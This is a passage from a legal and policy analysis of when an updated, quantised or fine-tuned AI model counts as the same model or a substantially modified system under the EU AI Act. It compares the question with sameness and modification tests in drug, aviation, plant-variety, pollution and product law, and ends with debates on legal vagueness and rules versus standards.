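| Retraining on the last twelve months of applications | Foreseen, and compliance | Not substantial if planned and the results stay within limits |
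| New scoring weights and a lower cut-off for the shortlist | Foreseen, and compliance | Not substantial within the range the vendor tested |
| Vendor installs a newer general-purpose model | Foreseen, and compliance | Substantial unless the plan set limits that the new model meets |

Extending the tool to all jobs keeps it within the same listed use, recruitment, so the Act's list does not show whether the tool's purpose has changed, though the vendor's description of that purpose might. Even if the description is broad enough to cover all jobs, the change could still affect compliance, because a tool tested on shop assistants may rank pharmacists badly.

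In the third variant, the personnel department changes the scoring through settings that the vendor provided. The vendor clearly foresaw that customers would change them. But it may have tested only cut-offs between 60 and 80 points out of 100, while the software accepts any number. A retailer that chooses 40 is then using a setting that the software allows but the vendor has not tested. Different people reach the shortlist, even though no code or training data has changed. A vendor could avoid the dispute by making the software refuse values outside the tested range.

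Replacing the underlying model is the largest technical change in the table and would alter the tool's accuracy considerably. CERRE leaves open whether it is among the changes the vendor anticipated. The Commission's rules for models don't settle this, because the developer's newer model might count as the same model as the old one under the lifecycle rule while the recruitment tool built on it counts as a new system.

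The answer matters a great deal to the retailer, because anyone other than the provider who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified version, with all of a provider's duties. A retailer could in principle become a provider because its personnel department adjusted a few settings.

### A hospital with four linked systems

In CERRE's second case, a hospital connects four systems from different vendors. Each has passed its own assessment and works acceptably by itself.

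- System A estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications within 30 days of an operation.
- System B suggests doses of anaesthetic during the operation and is more cautious with patients whom A rates as high-risk.
- System C watches patients on the ward and raises an alarm if they get worse. It uses tighter limits for patients in A's high-risk class and looser ones for the rest, so that staff don't face too many alarms.
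- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from C's estimates.

A's vendor recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The vendor had planned the update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification of A. But the update changes what A's scores mean for the other systems. Suppose the high-risk class starts at 10%, and A now gives an 80-year-old patient a risk of 8%, which is more accurate than the 12% it gave her before. She is no longer in the high-risk class, so C will monitor her with looser limits, which its vendor chose using the old scores. C may therefore miss a decline that it would previously have caught, and D may release her bed too early.

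It is hard to find the substantial modification in this case. A changed as planned. Nobody touched C, so it is doubtful whether there has been "a change" to C, even though it now performs worse. Ferrario's account, which tracks a system's performance over time, could account for the decline, but the Act's definition requires a change, not only a worse result.

If the linked systems were treated as one, the change would be part of a larger system whose behaviour has clearly altered. The Commission's combination rule can only be an analogy here, because Open Legal Blog Archive's *High-Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026) places it among the principles for the Act's listed uses, whereas the hospital's systems are medical devices or ordinary management software.

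The analogy also faces the problem of the many. A and B together influence the dose of anaesthetic, A and C influence the alarm, and A, C and D influence the discharge. If each kind of decision defines a combined system, the hospital has three overlapping systems that all include A. No one assessed any of these combinations, so there is no initial assessment in which a provider could have foreseen the update. It is also unclear who the provider would be. The hospital chose to connect the systems, but it may know little about how any of them works internally.

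A duty to warn would avoid some of these questions. The law could require A's vendor to tell every customer that the scores have shifted, and require the hospital to retest whatever uses them. This would require a record of which systems use A's scores, but nobody would have to decide how many systems the hospital has. CERRE finds that the Act largely does not specify how companies should notify one another of modifications.

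### Systems with no assessment to compare against

The definition of substantial modification compares a system with an earlier, assessed version, which general-purpose systems usually don't have. If a company builds a recruiting tool on a chatbot and has it rank applicants, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it changed the purpose, even if the chatbot itself is unchanged. CERRE contrasts this with an office where everyone has the chatbot and personnel staff use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' degrees but rank the candidates by hand. The Act does not specify where, between summarising and ranking, the purpose becomes recruitment.

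M-agent raises a further difficulty because it can take on tasks that nobody assigned to it. A manager might ask it to "get the new shop ready to open", and it might start sorting job applications. CERRE thinks the rule on changed purposes fits such cases badly, since no one decided to use the agent for recruitment. The Commission's draft would cover some of these cases earlier. Under the draft, a system's purpose includes high-risk uses if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. M-agent would then need an assessment from the beginning, which would at least provide a baseline. BSA objects that this replaces a test of purpose with a test of capability, because no provider of a general-purpose system can block every foreseeable high-risk use.

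### Using old test results for a new version

Before anyone relies on a certificate for a later version, someone has to show that the changes did not undermine the test results. They can show this without deciding whether the two versions are the same model.

#### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act, has a test for "similarly safe or safer models". It applies to models with systemic risk. The developer compares a new model with a safe reference model, separately for each risk, such as help with biological weapons. The new model passes if:

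- the developer can foresee no materially different way in which it could cause the harm;
- it scores no higher than the reference model on suitable short benchmarks for that risk, apart from a negligible margin of error;
- no known difference in its design, abilities, behaviour or safeguards gives reason to expect a greater risk.

The developer may ignore minor gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk. A model that passes gets lighter treatment. For example, the developer does not need independent outside evaluators for that risk.

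The test responds to dangerous gains in ability but not to harmless losses. A model that has become much worse at virology differs from the reference model, but that gives no reason to repeat the virology tests. This makes the test more useful for certificates than a test of sameness, which a model would fail after either kind of change.

If M-chat were large enough to fall under the Code, M-4bit would be a good candidate for comparison with it. Suppose M-chat answers 40% of the questions on a virology benchmark correctly and M-4bit answers 38%. M-4bit meets the second condition but could still fail the third. One of the quantised models Kaya tested produced harmful content more often than the original, so a copy can be slightly less capable and also more likely to produce harmful content. A developer that ran only the benchmarks would not detect this.

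Because the Code allows minor gains, a series of models could rise from 40% to 42% and then to 44%. The Code limits this by requiring that the reference model either went through the full risk assessment with acceptable results or was on the market before the Code came out. A model that the developer accepted only by comparison cannot serve as the next reference, so the developer has to compare the model at 44% with the one at 40%. Older models that never had a full assessment are a weak point, although the developer must know them well and have no reason to think their risks unacceptable. "Minor", "material" and "negligible" remain vague, and the developer is the first to apply them.

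#### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes to a medical device when it approves the device itself. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI software in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new application.

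A plan for the hospital's System A might allow retraining every three months on records from the same kinds of patients. The protocol could require the new version to identify at least 90% of the patients who later have complications, and to do no more than one percentage point worse than the authorised version in any age group. A version that missed either target would not be used. Anyone with the test results could tell whether an update fell within the plan.

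Plans are precise because they cover very little. The FDA recommends that they contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and the device must normally keep its intended use. If A's vendor wanted to add heart scans as a new kind of input, and the plan did not mention them, the ordinary test would apply. For many devices, that test is whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is about as vague as the EU's definition. A plan reduces the number of updates that need this test.

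American law also fixes the baseline for comparing a new device with an existing one. Manufacturers can often get a new device authorised by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally authorised, without any changes made under the plan. A series of permitted updates therefore can't shift the standard for the next device.

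The AI Act's exemption for changes fixed in advance is similar, but an FDA reviewer sees the manufacturer's plan before it takes effect, while the provider of a recruitment tool in the EU can approve its own plan. Neither arrangement would have protected the 80-year-old in CERRE's hospital if A's plan set targets for A alone. The plan would also have had to include a check on the systems that use A's scores, and A's vendor may not know which systems those are.

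#### California's SB 813

Senate Bill 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in 2025, proposed that the state's Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself in court if someone sued over an injury or property damage.

The 2025 text left the private organisations to decide how much a certified model could change before it needed a new certificate. Each applicant for designation had to explain how it would set the scope and duration of its certificates, including technical thresholds for updates that would require certification again. One organisation might have set the threshold at a tenth of the original training compute, and another at a five-point change on a set of safety tests.

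Any such threshold could have been perfectly sharp, and an organisation could have revised its own much faster than a legislature could. But developers would have been free to choose among the organisations, and a developer that frequently updates its model has reason to prefer a generous threshold. The Attorney General could have refused or withdrawn a designation, but would have needed some view of how much change was too much to judge whether a threshold was too generous. Two organisations might also have set different thresholds. If both had certified M-chat, one update could have ended the first certificate and left the second in force, and a court hearing a claim about M-chat would have had to ask which certificate the developer was relying on.

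## How other fields of law define sameness and substantial change

A court deciding whether an update ended M-chat's certificate will find little AI case law. But for decades, regulators have had to decide when a changed drug, aircraft or machine counts as a new one. Some of their rules may apply to AI directly. Ferrario argues that the AI Act largely leaves the question of when two systems count as the same to sector-specific and harmonisation rules.

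### Drugs for rare diseases

In the United States, a company that develops a drug for a rare disease can get seven years of exclusivity, during which the FDA will not approve a competitor's version of the "same drug" for the same use. A disease normally counts as rare if it has fewer than 200,000 patients in the country, but there is no numerical threshold for whether two drugs are the same. *Orphan Drugs*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), defines "same drug."

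Two drugs made of small molecules are the same if they treat the same condition and share an active moiety, which is the part of the molecule responsible for the effect. A company can't escape by selling a different salt of it. Drugs made of large molecules are the same if they share their "principal molecular structural features", and the regulation applies this differently to each type:

- Two proteins are the same despite minor differences in their sequence of amino acids.
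- Two polysaccharides (chains of sugars) are the same if their repeating units are identical, however many units each chain has.
- Two polynucleotides, such as strands of DNA, are the same only if their sequence and backbone are identical.
- Complex products that chemists can only partly define, such as two live viral vaccines for one disease, are the same by default.

Under an exception to all of these rules, a later drug is not the "same" if its maker shows that it is clinically superior. A drug is clinically superior if it is more effective, is safer for a substantial share of patients or, in unusual cases, makes a major contribution to patient care in some other way.

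The multiple sclerosis drugs Avonex and Rebif both contain interferon beta-1a with the same amino acid sequence, but patients take Rebif in larger and more frequent doses. Avonex still had exclusivity when Rebif's maker ran a trial comparing the two. After 24 weeks, about 75% of the patients on Rebif had not relapsed, against 63% of those on Avonex. The FDA found Rebif clinically superior and approved it in 2002 as a different drug.

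Whether two products are the "same drug" therefore depends on which came first, so the term does not describe an identity relation. If Rebif had held the exclusivity, Avonex would have counted as the same drug, because it was no better. The definition makes sense only given its purpose, which is to reward the first company without keeping a better treatment from patients.

The exception also led to litigation. In 2014 a federal court ordered the FDA to grant exclusivity to Gralise, a once-daily form of an older painkiller, although its maker had not shown it was superior. The court held that the statute, as then worded, did not allow the FDA to require proof of superiority. Congress restored the FDA's approach in 2017, as Camargo's *Orphan exclusivity for same drug* recounts.

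Gene therapies did not fit the existing categories well. They usually consist of a transgene (the gene that the treatment delivers) and a vector (the carrier, often a modified virus). FDA's nonbinding guidance *Interpreting Sameness of Gene Therapy Products Under the Orphan Drug Regulations* (2021) generally treats two products as different if either component differs. Vectors from separate viral groups count as different. Vectors from the same group, such as the viruses AAV2 and AAV5, count as different when the differences affect properties such as which tissues they enter or how well they avoid the immune system.

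But "minor differences" in the gene or carrier do not count, and the FDA decides case by case which differences are minor and whether AAV2 and a variant of it are the same. Even products that match in both components may count as different because of other features, such as the genetic switches that control the transgene. Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes guidance on orphan drug sameness of gene therapies* notes that the guidance makes few definite statements and leaves much else to case-by-case decisions. The guidance improves on the bare term "same drug" by naming the right components to compare, but "minor" is also vague.

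### Aircraft

An American aircraft maker needs a type certificate, the Federal Aviation Administration's approval of a design. The eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires the maker to apply for a new certificate if a design change is "so extensive that a substantially complete investigation of compliance" is needed. Aviation lawyers call such a change "substantial", and the whole aircraft must then meet current safety standards.

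A lesser change can still be "significant", in which case the maker must generally bring the changed parts and the areas they affect up to current standards, while the rest of the aircraft keeps the old ones. Under the eCFR, a change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. The FAA must consider each change together with all relevant earlier ones.

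This last requirement is a response to a real sorites. The FAA's 1997 proposal for the rule described makers repeatedly amending one certificate until the latest model was substantially different from the original, although each model might differ little from the one before. The FAA's final rule, *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000), cited the trend towards fewer new designs and more products with multiple changes.

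The Boeing 737 MAX became the best-known hard case. The FAA approved it in March 2017 by amending a type certificate from 1967. Boeing had fitted larger engines further forward on the wing and added software that could push the nose down based on data from a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. An international panel of aviation authorities recommended in 2019 that regulators assess every change for its effect on the whole aircraft, and Congress ordered the FAA to revisit its rules. Amending the old certificate limited how much of the aircraft the FAA examined against current standards, although requiring a new certificate would not by itself have exposed the fault in the software.

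#### A proposal to use numbers

The FAA then asked a committee, made up largely of manufacturers, to evaluate objective criteria for "substantial". The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024) found that the existing examples in guidance had led to inconsistent decisions, and that no single percentage would separate substantial changes from the rest. Airbus had increased the weight and thrust of its single-aisle aircraft by about 30%, and Cessna had increased those of one business jet by up to 87%, but neither change had required a substantially complete investigation.

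The committee proposed a combination instead. A change to a large airliner would be substantial if it met at least three of five criteria:

- a new main configuration or overall construction, such as a move from metal to composites;
- a large change to the airframe, such as a fuselage more than 40% longer or a wing with over 30% more area;
- accumulated changes to critical systems that "extensively" affect the aircraft's architecture or the crew's controls and displays;
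- an engine that works on different principles;
- a change of more than 45% in thrust or maximum take-off weight.

The numbers leave less room for argument, but they don't eliminate it. The 737 MAX 8's maximum takeoff weight is more than 60% above that of the first 737, so the MAX 8 would meet the weight criterion if the first 737 were the baseline. It would need to meet two more criteria. One could be the criterion on accumulated systems changes, but that depends on whether decades of new displays and software affect the crew's controls "extensively", which is the kind of question the numbers were supposed to settle.

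The committee also disagreed with the aviation authorities over the baseline. The authorities wanted to measure every change against a "reference type design", usually the original one, so that small changes could not add up unnoticed. The committee generally opposed this. If the authorities insisted, it wanted makers to be able to add a later version as a new reference after reinvestigating the whole aircraft. It also wanted a separate reference for each branch of a product family, because products do not develop in a single line. Its draft rule lists several exemptions, ending with "other changes found to be acceptable to the FAA", which restores much of the discretion that the criteria removed.

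Automation also produces borderline cases. The committee's tables for small aircraft classify a system that routinely lands the aircraft as a significant change, but a system that lands it only in an emergency as not significant. According to a note beside the second entry, not everyone at the FAA agrees, because the emergency system can introduce failures into brakes that used to be purely mechanical.

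### Plant varieties

A breeder's rights in a rose variety could lose much of their value if a competitor were free to change the rose's colour and sell the result. The 1991 version of the UPOV Convention, the main treaty on plant breeders' rights, therefore extends those rights to "essentially derived" varieties. UPOV's *Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties under the 1991 Act* (2023) sets out the conditions. The new variety must be predominantly derived from the initial variety and keep its essential characteristics. It must also be clearly distinguishable from the initial variety, but match it in those characteristics except for differences caused by the act of derivation.

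An essentially derived variety is a new variety with its own name, and its breeder can have rights in it. But anyone who sells it also needs permission from the breeder of the protected initial variety. Under the treaty, descent therefore has legal consequences even though the two varieties are distinct.

According to the notes, a variety is predominantly derived only if it keeps "almost the whole genome" of the initial variety. A variety with a single parent, such as a mutant or a gene-edited plant, automatically counts as predominantly derived. For a variety with several parents, the notes suggest that genetic similarity thresholds "might be defined" for each crop. Similarity alone is not enough to show derivation, because two breeders working separately towards the same goal can produce similar plants, and sister plants from one cross are not derived from each other.

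In the Dutch courts, the breeder Danziger claimed that a rival's baby's breath variety, Blancanieves, was essentially derived from its own Million Stars, and relied on the similarity of their DNA. An appeal court in The Hague rejected the claim in 2009 because the plants differed in many visible characteristics. The 2023 notes, by contrast, put no upper limit on the number of differences, which may even include essential characteristics. The Dutch plant variety board, the Raad voor plantenrassen, observes in *New version Explanatory Notes on Essentially Derived Varieties* that the notes widen the protection of initial varieties. The words of the treaty had not changed since 1991, and the notes are not binding.

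Whether a gene-edited plant variety counts as "essentially derived" is also a matter of interpretation. In *Do New Breeding Techniques in Ornamentals and Fruits Lead to Essentially Derived Varieties?*, Krieger, De Keyser and De Riek (2020) answered "It depends!", citing the law's definition and how courts read it. In 2023, UPOV settled part of the question by treating every gene-edited variety with a single parent as predominantly derived.

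The notes also cover long chains, in which variety B comes from A, C from B and so on to Z. All of them can be essentially derived from A, and only A's breeder has rights over the others. A is therefore the baseline for every variety, but it is unclear how far a variety can drift from A in total and still count as derived from it. If each variety kept 95% of the genome of the one before, the fourteenth variety after A would keep only about 49% of A's. It is hard to see how that plant could still be predominantly derived from A, even though each variety meets the test when compared with the one before.

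No official decides these cases in advance, and the treaty gives the plant-rights authority no role. The owner of the initial variety has to raise the matter, and if there is enough evidence, the other breeder may have to prove that their variety is not essentially derived. *Explanatory Notes (EXN) on Essentially Derived Varieties (EDV)*, from the international growers' association AIPH, says the few national judgments were so inconsistent that going to court became too risky.

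### Sources of air pollution

The US Clean Air Act exempted existing power stations and factories from many of the controls it required of new ones, until their owners "modified" them. A modification is any physical change, or change in the method of operation, that increases the amount of a pollutant the plant emits or adds a new pollutant. Read literally, this definition could cover replacing a worn pipe, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) excluded "routine maintenance, repair and replacement". It decided whether work was routine by looking at its nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost. In 1990 a federal appeals court agreed with the EPA that a Wisconsin company's plan to replace major parts of its ageing coal plant was not routine.

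In 2003 the EPA tried to replace this judgement with a number. An owner could install equivalent parts without a new permit if they cost no more than 20% of what it would cost to replace the whole unit and did not alter its basic design. For a unit that would cost $500 million to replace, the limit was $100 million. An accountant could have checked in advance whether the parts were within that limit.

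New York and other states sued, and a federal appeals court struck down the rule in *New York v. EPA* (2006). Congress had written "any physical change", and the judges held that "any" covered expensive replacements as well as transformations of the plant. The EPA could perhaps have exempted trivial changes, but it could not exempt a change that raised emissions just because it cost little relative to the unit. The older case-by-case exemption remained.

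The number failed because it measured cost, while the statute was about emissions. The Commission's one-third guideline for AI models is open to a similar complaint because it measures compute. A model such as DeepSeek's R1 can gain a lot of ability from little extra training. The legal position differs, however, because the AI Act has no equivalent of "any physical change" and the Commission presents its fraction only as an indication.

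A test based on emissions also requires a choice of measure, such as the hourly rate or the annual total. Duke Energy rebuilt parts of its coal-fired units so that it could run them for more hours, which would increase their annual emissions but not their hourly rate. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that the EPA could use the hourly rate in one programme and the annual total in another, although Congress had used the same definition of "modification" for both.

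### Products in the EU

The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product law, treats a modified product as new if the change alters its original performance, purpose or type in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a different kind of hazard or raises the level of risk. This applies only once someone supplies the modified product or, under some laws, puts it into service. Whoever made the change then takes over the manufacturer's duties. The guide treats software updates as maintenance unless they could affect the product's compliance.

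The Machinery Regulation of 2023 has a narrower test. A physical or digital change is a substantial modification only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. That hazard or risk must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

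Suppose a factory speeds up a conveyor belt beyond anything its maker planned. Workers are now more likely to trap a hand, but the change is not substantial if the existing guards are still adequate. It is substantial if the factory needs a new light barrier and has to rewire the emergency stop to accommodate it. The drafters made the test depend on what an engineer has to do in response, rather than on how much more dangerous the machine has become. People can still disagree about whether a new guard is necessary, but they can inspect the machine to check.

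For software and connected devices, the Cyber Resilience Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that affects compliance with its cybersecurity requirements or alters the purpose for which the product was assessed. Unlike the AI Act's definition, it has no express exemption for changes that the manufacturer planned. Under the recitals, a security update that reduces risk and does not change the product's purpose is not a substantial modification, and neither, generally, is adding a language to the menus. A new feature can be one, such as an added input field, because it gives attackers another way in.

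In July 2026, the European Commission announced non-binding guidance on "substantial modification" and other questions under the Cyber Resilience Act, with flowcharts and 67 practical examples (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). Companies have some time to use it because the Act's main obligations apply from 11 December 2027. The examples resolve only the cases they describe and similar ones, though guidance on such a phrase may not be able to do more.

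### The five approaches compared

| Law | Property tested | Number | Who decides | Answer in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rare-disease drugs | Molecular structure, use and clinical benefit | None for sameness | FDA | Provisional |
| US aircraft | How much of the design needs investigating again | None in the rule; several proposed | FAA | Yes |
| Plant varieties | Genetic descent and essential characteristics | None; thresholds possible for each crop | Breeders, then courts | No |
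| US pollution sources | Physical or operational change that raises emissions | 20% of replacement cost, struck down | Owner, then EPA and courts | Yes, on request |
| EU products | Risk, compliance or purpose | None | Usually whoever makes the change | Usually no |

The FDA's first answer to a drug company is provisional because the agency asks for stronger evidence later. To obtain orphan status for a drug that is otherwise the same as an approved one, a company needs a "plausible hypothesis" that its version may be superior. To obtain exclusivity, it has to demonstrate superiority when the FDA approves the drug. A company can therefore start work with some official support but can't be sure it will get exclusivity.

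None of these laws has a workable numerical test for sameness or substantial change. In some fields, such as aviation, people can still plan with some confidence, mostly because an official reviews their proposal before they go ahead.

### What fits AI models

The plant rules fit model lineage most closely. M-chat, M-4bit and M-code each have one parent, so a register could list all three as derived from M. Because predominant derivation allows only one initial variety, the families would not overlap. M-merge would belong to M's family if nearly all of it came from M, but if its parents contributed equally, it would belong to neither family and neither set of duties would apply. M-mini would also fall outside the duties, as similar plants bred independently do, even though its maker trained it directly on M-chat's replies.

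"Almost the whole genome" is harder to apply to AI models. Further training can shift nearly every weight slightly, so a count of unchanged weights might make M-chat look unrelated to M. The tests by Zhu and colleagues can detect the relationship, but they do not measure what percentage of M was inherited.

The FAA's middle category, in which only the changed and affected areas must meet new standards, would suit the parts around a model. If M-agent's maker replaces its browser, an assessor can concentrate on whatever uses the browser. The category suits weights badly, because nobody can yet reliably identify which part of a network extra training has affected, and Betley and colleagues found that narrow training can have wide effects. Even aircraft engineers, who have drawings and a century of experience of how parts interact, overlook some effects of changes.

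The most obvious mismatch between these rules and AI is the speed of change. The aviation committee asked for a five-year transition to any new rule, to match its members' planning cycles. Officials could not examine every checkpoint from a developer that updates as often as Cursor, so prior approval would have to be limited to major versions or to a range of changes agreed beforehand, as in the FDA's change control plans. The Cyber Resilience Act is a better model, since its drafters expected constant updates and sorted them by their effect on risk. But a security patch, which fixes a known fault, is easier to sort this way than retraining, whose effects a developer discovers by testing.

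Drug law also has a useful default, under which two vaccines that nobody can fully describe count as the same until a company proves a relevant difference. A regulator could likewise extend M-chat's duties to every model derived from it until the maker showed that the risk was materially lower. Certificates would need the opposite presumption, so that each altered build lost M-chat's certificate until someone showed that it was no more dangerous. Neither presumption requires a measure of sameness, but the regulator would have to define "materially lower" and "no more dangerous".

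Checking that a copy matches the original is easier for AI models than for anything regulated in the older fields, because model weights can be copied exactly. Two aircraft of one type are never exactly alike, so the FAA has to check that makers build each one to the approved design. An official can check a copy of M-chat's weights with a hash, and a finding about the weights then holds for every copy with the same hash. But anyone who downloads M can alter it and pass it on, whereas a power station stays at one address, where an inspector can find it. Even in Ferrario's hospital example, where the provider had licensed the triage system to twelve institutions, one hospital's engineers were changing theirs without the provider's oversight. An assessor who examined the provider's copy would have learned little about the hospital's altered version.

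## Whether any definition can settle every case

Regulators of drugs and aircraft have not found, in decades, measurable definitions of their own terms that settle every case, and some legal philosophers think that vagueness in law is unavoidable. Legislators may have the same difficulty with "same model", even if they define it by measurable facts, such as whether a hash shows that a copy of M-chat is identical to the file that an assessor tested.

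### The argument for a sharp definition

The argument that legislators can remove the vagueness runs:

1. A legislature may give a word any meaning within a statute.
2. Some properties have exactly one value in each case, such as the hash of a model's weights or the number of operations used to train it.
3. A definition that mentions only such properties gives the answer "same" or "different" for every pair of models.
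4. Therefore a legislature can define "same model" so that every case has an answer.

The first premise is nearly true. The EU institutions' *Joint Practical Guide* advises legislative drafters to keep to a term's ordinary, legal or technical meaning as far as possible, but a legislature can ignore this advice. Courts are a bigger obstacle. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a woman had put irritant chemicals on another woman's door knob, car and mailbox, causing a minor burn. Congress's definition of "chemical weapon", read literally, covered this, but the Supreme Court held that the statute did not apply, partly because hardly anyone would call what she used a chemical weapon. A court might be similarly reluctant to hold that a developer had lost a certificate by correcting a spelling mistake in the file that contains M-chat's weights.

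The second premise requires some preparatory work from the drafter. A hash has one value for each file, so the drafter has to specify the file. An operation count has one value only after someone decides which operations count as training, and the Commission's annex gives examples instead of a complete list. Even ordinary numerical terms have a few borderline cases. Soames (2010), in *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation*, considers whether a person born exactly 21 years ago today is "over 21", which might depend on the hour of birth and the time zone. Such cases are rare enough for a legislature to tolerate.

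Once this work is done, the argument succeeds if "settling every case" means only that an answer exists, which is the weakest reading. On the second reading, people must also be able to find the answer. An official with both files can compare their hashes in minutes, but one with only API access cannot. A missing record of training compute may be impossible to reconstruct. A legislature can reduce this problem by requiring developers to keep records and give officials access.

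The argument does not show that the answer serves the rule's purpose. When an insurance officer asked Soames whether his children were young enough for his policy, he replied that both were over 21. She called this too vague, because some children qualified until 26. His answer had a precise meaning but did not tell her whether his children qualified. Similarly, someone deciding whether to rely on M-chat's certificate learns little from hearing that M-4bit is "different" because its hash is different.

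### The argument for inherent vagueness

The opposing argument starts from the purpose of the terms:

1. Legislators use terms such as "substantially modified" to pick out changes that matter for risk.
2. Risk changes by degrees and in ways that nobody foresees.
3. A term that tracks something of this kind has borderline cases.
4. Therefore any definition that serves its purpose has borderline cases.

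The first premise does not hold for every rule. If a register exists only to trace copies of a particular file, a hash is sufficient. A rule about who paid for computation doesn't track risk directly either. The premise fits certificates and reports on dangerous capabilities much better.

The behaviour of fine-tuned and quantised models provides good evidence for the second premise. Diana Raffman's chapter *Vagueness in Law* (2016) takes a similar view of law in general. Courts sometimes have to draw a sharp boundary between cases that differ only slightly, and she attributes this to the lack of natural breaks in what the law regulates rather than to the vagueness of legal language. On her view, replacing "substantial" with a more exact word would not make the line any easier to justify.

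The third premise is the weak one, because "tracks" can mean "matches perfectly" or "matches well enough". The danger of driving rises smoothly with speed, but "above 30 miles per hour" is a sharp condition. It covers a careful driver doing 31 on an empty road but not a driver doing 29 in thick fog. Legislators accept these errors because the limit still prevents many accidents. Because risk is gradual, a sharp definition will misclassify some models, but it does not follow that a useful definition has to be vague.

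The two arguments are therefore compatible. A legislature can have a definition that always gives an answer, as long as it accepts that some answers will not fit the law's purpose. Whether there are too many of these wrong answers is itself a matter of degree.

Timothy Endicott makes a stronger claim in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication* (1997), where he argues that nobody can eliminate vagueness from law. He suggests more tentatively that the resulting uncertainty is not marginal. In *Vagueness in Law* (2000), he argues that the law's resources besides legislators' words are commonly vague too, in reply to theorists who had appealed to those resources. Even if a law used hashes, for example, its penalties might depend on the severity of a violation, as California's do. Everyone could then agree that the hashes differed and still disagree about whether the penalty should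 be $10,000 or $1 million.

### Whether vagueness is useful

Endicott also thinks that vague laws are sometimes better than precise ones. His example, which Soames discusses, is a 1933 British statute that makes it an offence to neglect a child under sixteen in a way likely to cause unnecessary suffering or injury to health. Parents can't tell from the statute how old a babysitter must be. A rule against leaving a child under ten with anyone under fourteen would give them a definite age, but it would miss most forms of neglect and penalise some harmless arrangements.

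Soames agrees, but attributes part of the benefit to features other than vagueness. "Neglect" is very general and has many dimensions, such as food, medical care and company, and good care in one can partly make up for poor care in another. He doubts anyone could list the specific behaviour that makes up even the clear cases. "Substantially modified" is similar, since a model can gain skills, lose refusals and acquire new tools at once. But officials have much less experience of modified AI models than judges, social workers and parents have of children, so they may agree on fewer clear cases.

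Legislators can also use a vague word to leave decisions to people who will know more. Roy Sorensen objected to this defence of vagueness in "Vagueness Has No Function in Law" (2001). By his argument, if M-4bit is a true borderline case, no judge can discover whether it is "substantially modified", so leaving the question to a judge achieves nothing. He also holds that judges who announce an answer in such a case are lying, because they can't believe it. He thinks people who praise vagueness are usually praising generality.

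Lanius, in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, agrees that most arguments for the value of vagueness confuse it with generality. But he argues that vagueness has a function in law, and that Sorensen is wrong to accuse judges of systematic lying. His example is the Supreme Court's order that American schools end racial segregation "with all deliberate speed", a phrase the Court presumably chose because it was vague. Hrafn Asgeirsson, who develops the subject in *The Nature and Value of Vagueness in the Law* (2020), replies that delegation can be worthwhile even if the delegate is no better at answering the original question. An official who examines M-4bit in 2028 may have test results that no legislator had in 2025, and can use them to choose a sensible line even if there was no hidden line to discover.

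Soames's account of interpretation helps answer the charge that judges lie. He imagines a town council that, after a series of assaults, bans schoolchildren from accepting lifts from "strangers". A girl accepts one from a harmless old lady she has nodded to several times but never spoken to. The wording doesn't settle whether the lady is a stranger, so a court that acquits the girl makes the law more precise. The court does this by following the council's purpose, which Soames considers a legitimate, limited form of lawmaking. On that view, the verdict is a decision about how to apply the word, and judges could avoid seeming dishonest by saying so.

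In *Clarity, Thoughtfulness, and the Rule of Law*, Jeremy Waldron defends words such as "reasonable" and "excessive" for another reason. He distinguishes these value terms from vagueness in the philosophers' sense and suggests that they may respect people's intelligence more than exact rules do. A driver who must keep to a "reasonable" speed has to think about rain, traffic and children. He also gives the objection that a person's judgement may differ from that of the officials who enforce the law. A developer who decides that M-4bit is not "substantially modified" faces that problem if the Attorney General later disagrees.

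Vagueness can also make people more cautious. Soames describes a college administrator who needs every department to cut its budget by at least 10%. Departments told to cut 10% may cut exactly that, but the richer ones may cut much more if the administrator instead demands "the maximum reductions possible" and threatens to close the graduate programmes of any that do too little. An AI developer might likewise publish a report on a doubtful update to be safe. But this depends on the penalty. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company large enough to face it. The EU's fines, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, give developers a stronger reason for caution.

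Asgeirsson's general advice is to compare the consequences of precision and vagueness for the law in question. None of these philosophers shows that vagueness in "same model" is valuable in itself.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers discuss this comparison as a choice between rules and standards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing. Officials decide what a rule requires before people act, but decide much of what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply.

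Suppose a regulator could spend €5 million developing a numerical test for "substantial modification", and checking an update against it would then cost €2,000. If the regulator leaves the phrase undefined, there is no initial cost, but each update requires €50,000 of work by lawyers and assessors. For n updates, the totals are:

- rule: €5,000,000 + €2,000 × n
- standard: €50,000 × n

The rule becomes cheaper than the standard at the 105th update, which takes almost two years at 60 updates a year. If a new training technique makes the test useless after one year, the regulator and the companies will have spent €5.12 million on the rule, against €3 million for the standard. If the test lasts three years, the rule costs €5.36 million and the standard €9 million. AI developers release updates unusually often, which favours the rule, but AI techniques also change unusually quickly, which favours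 the standard.

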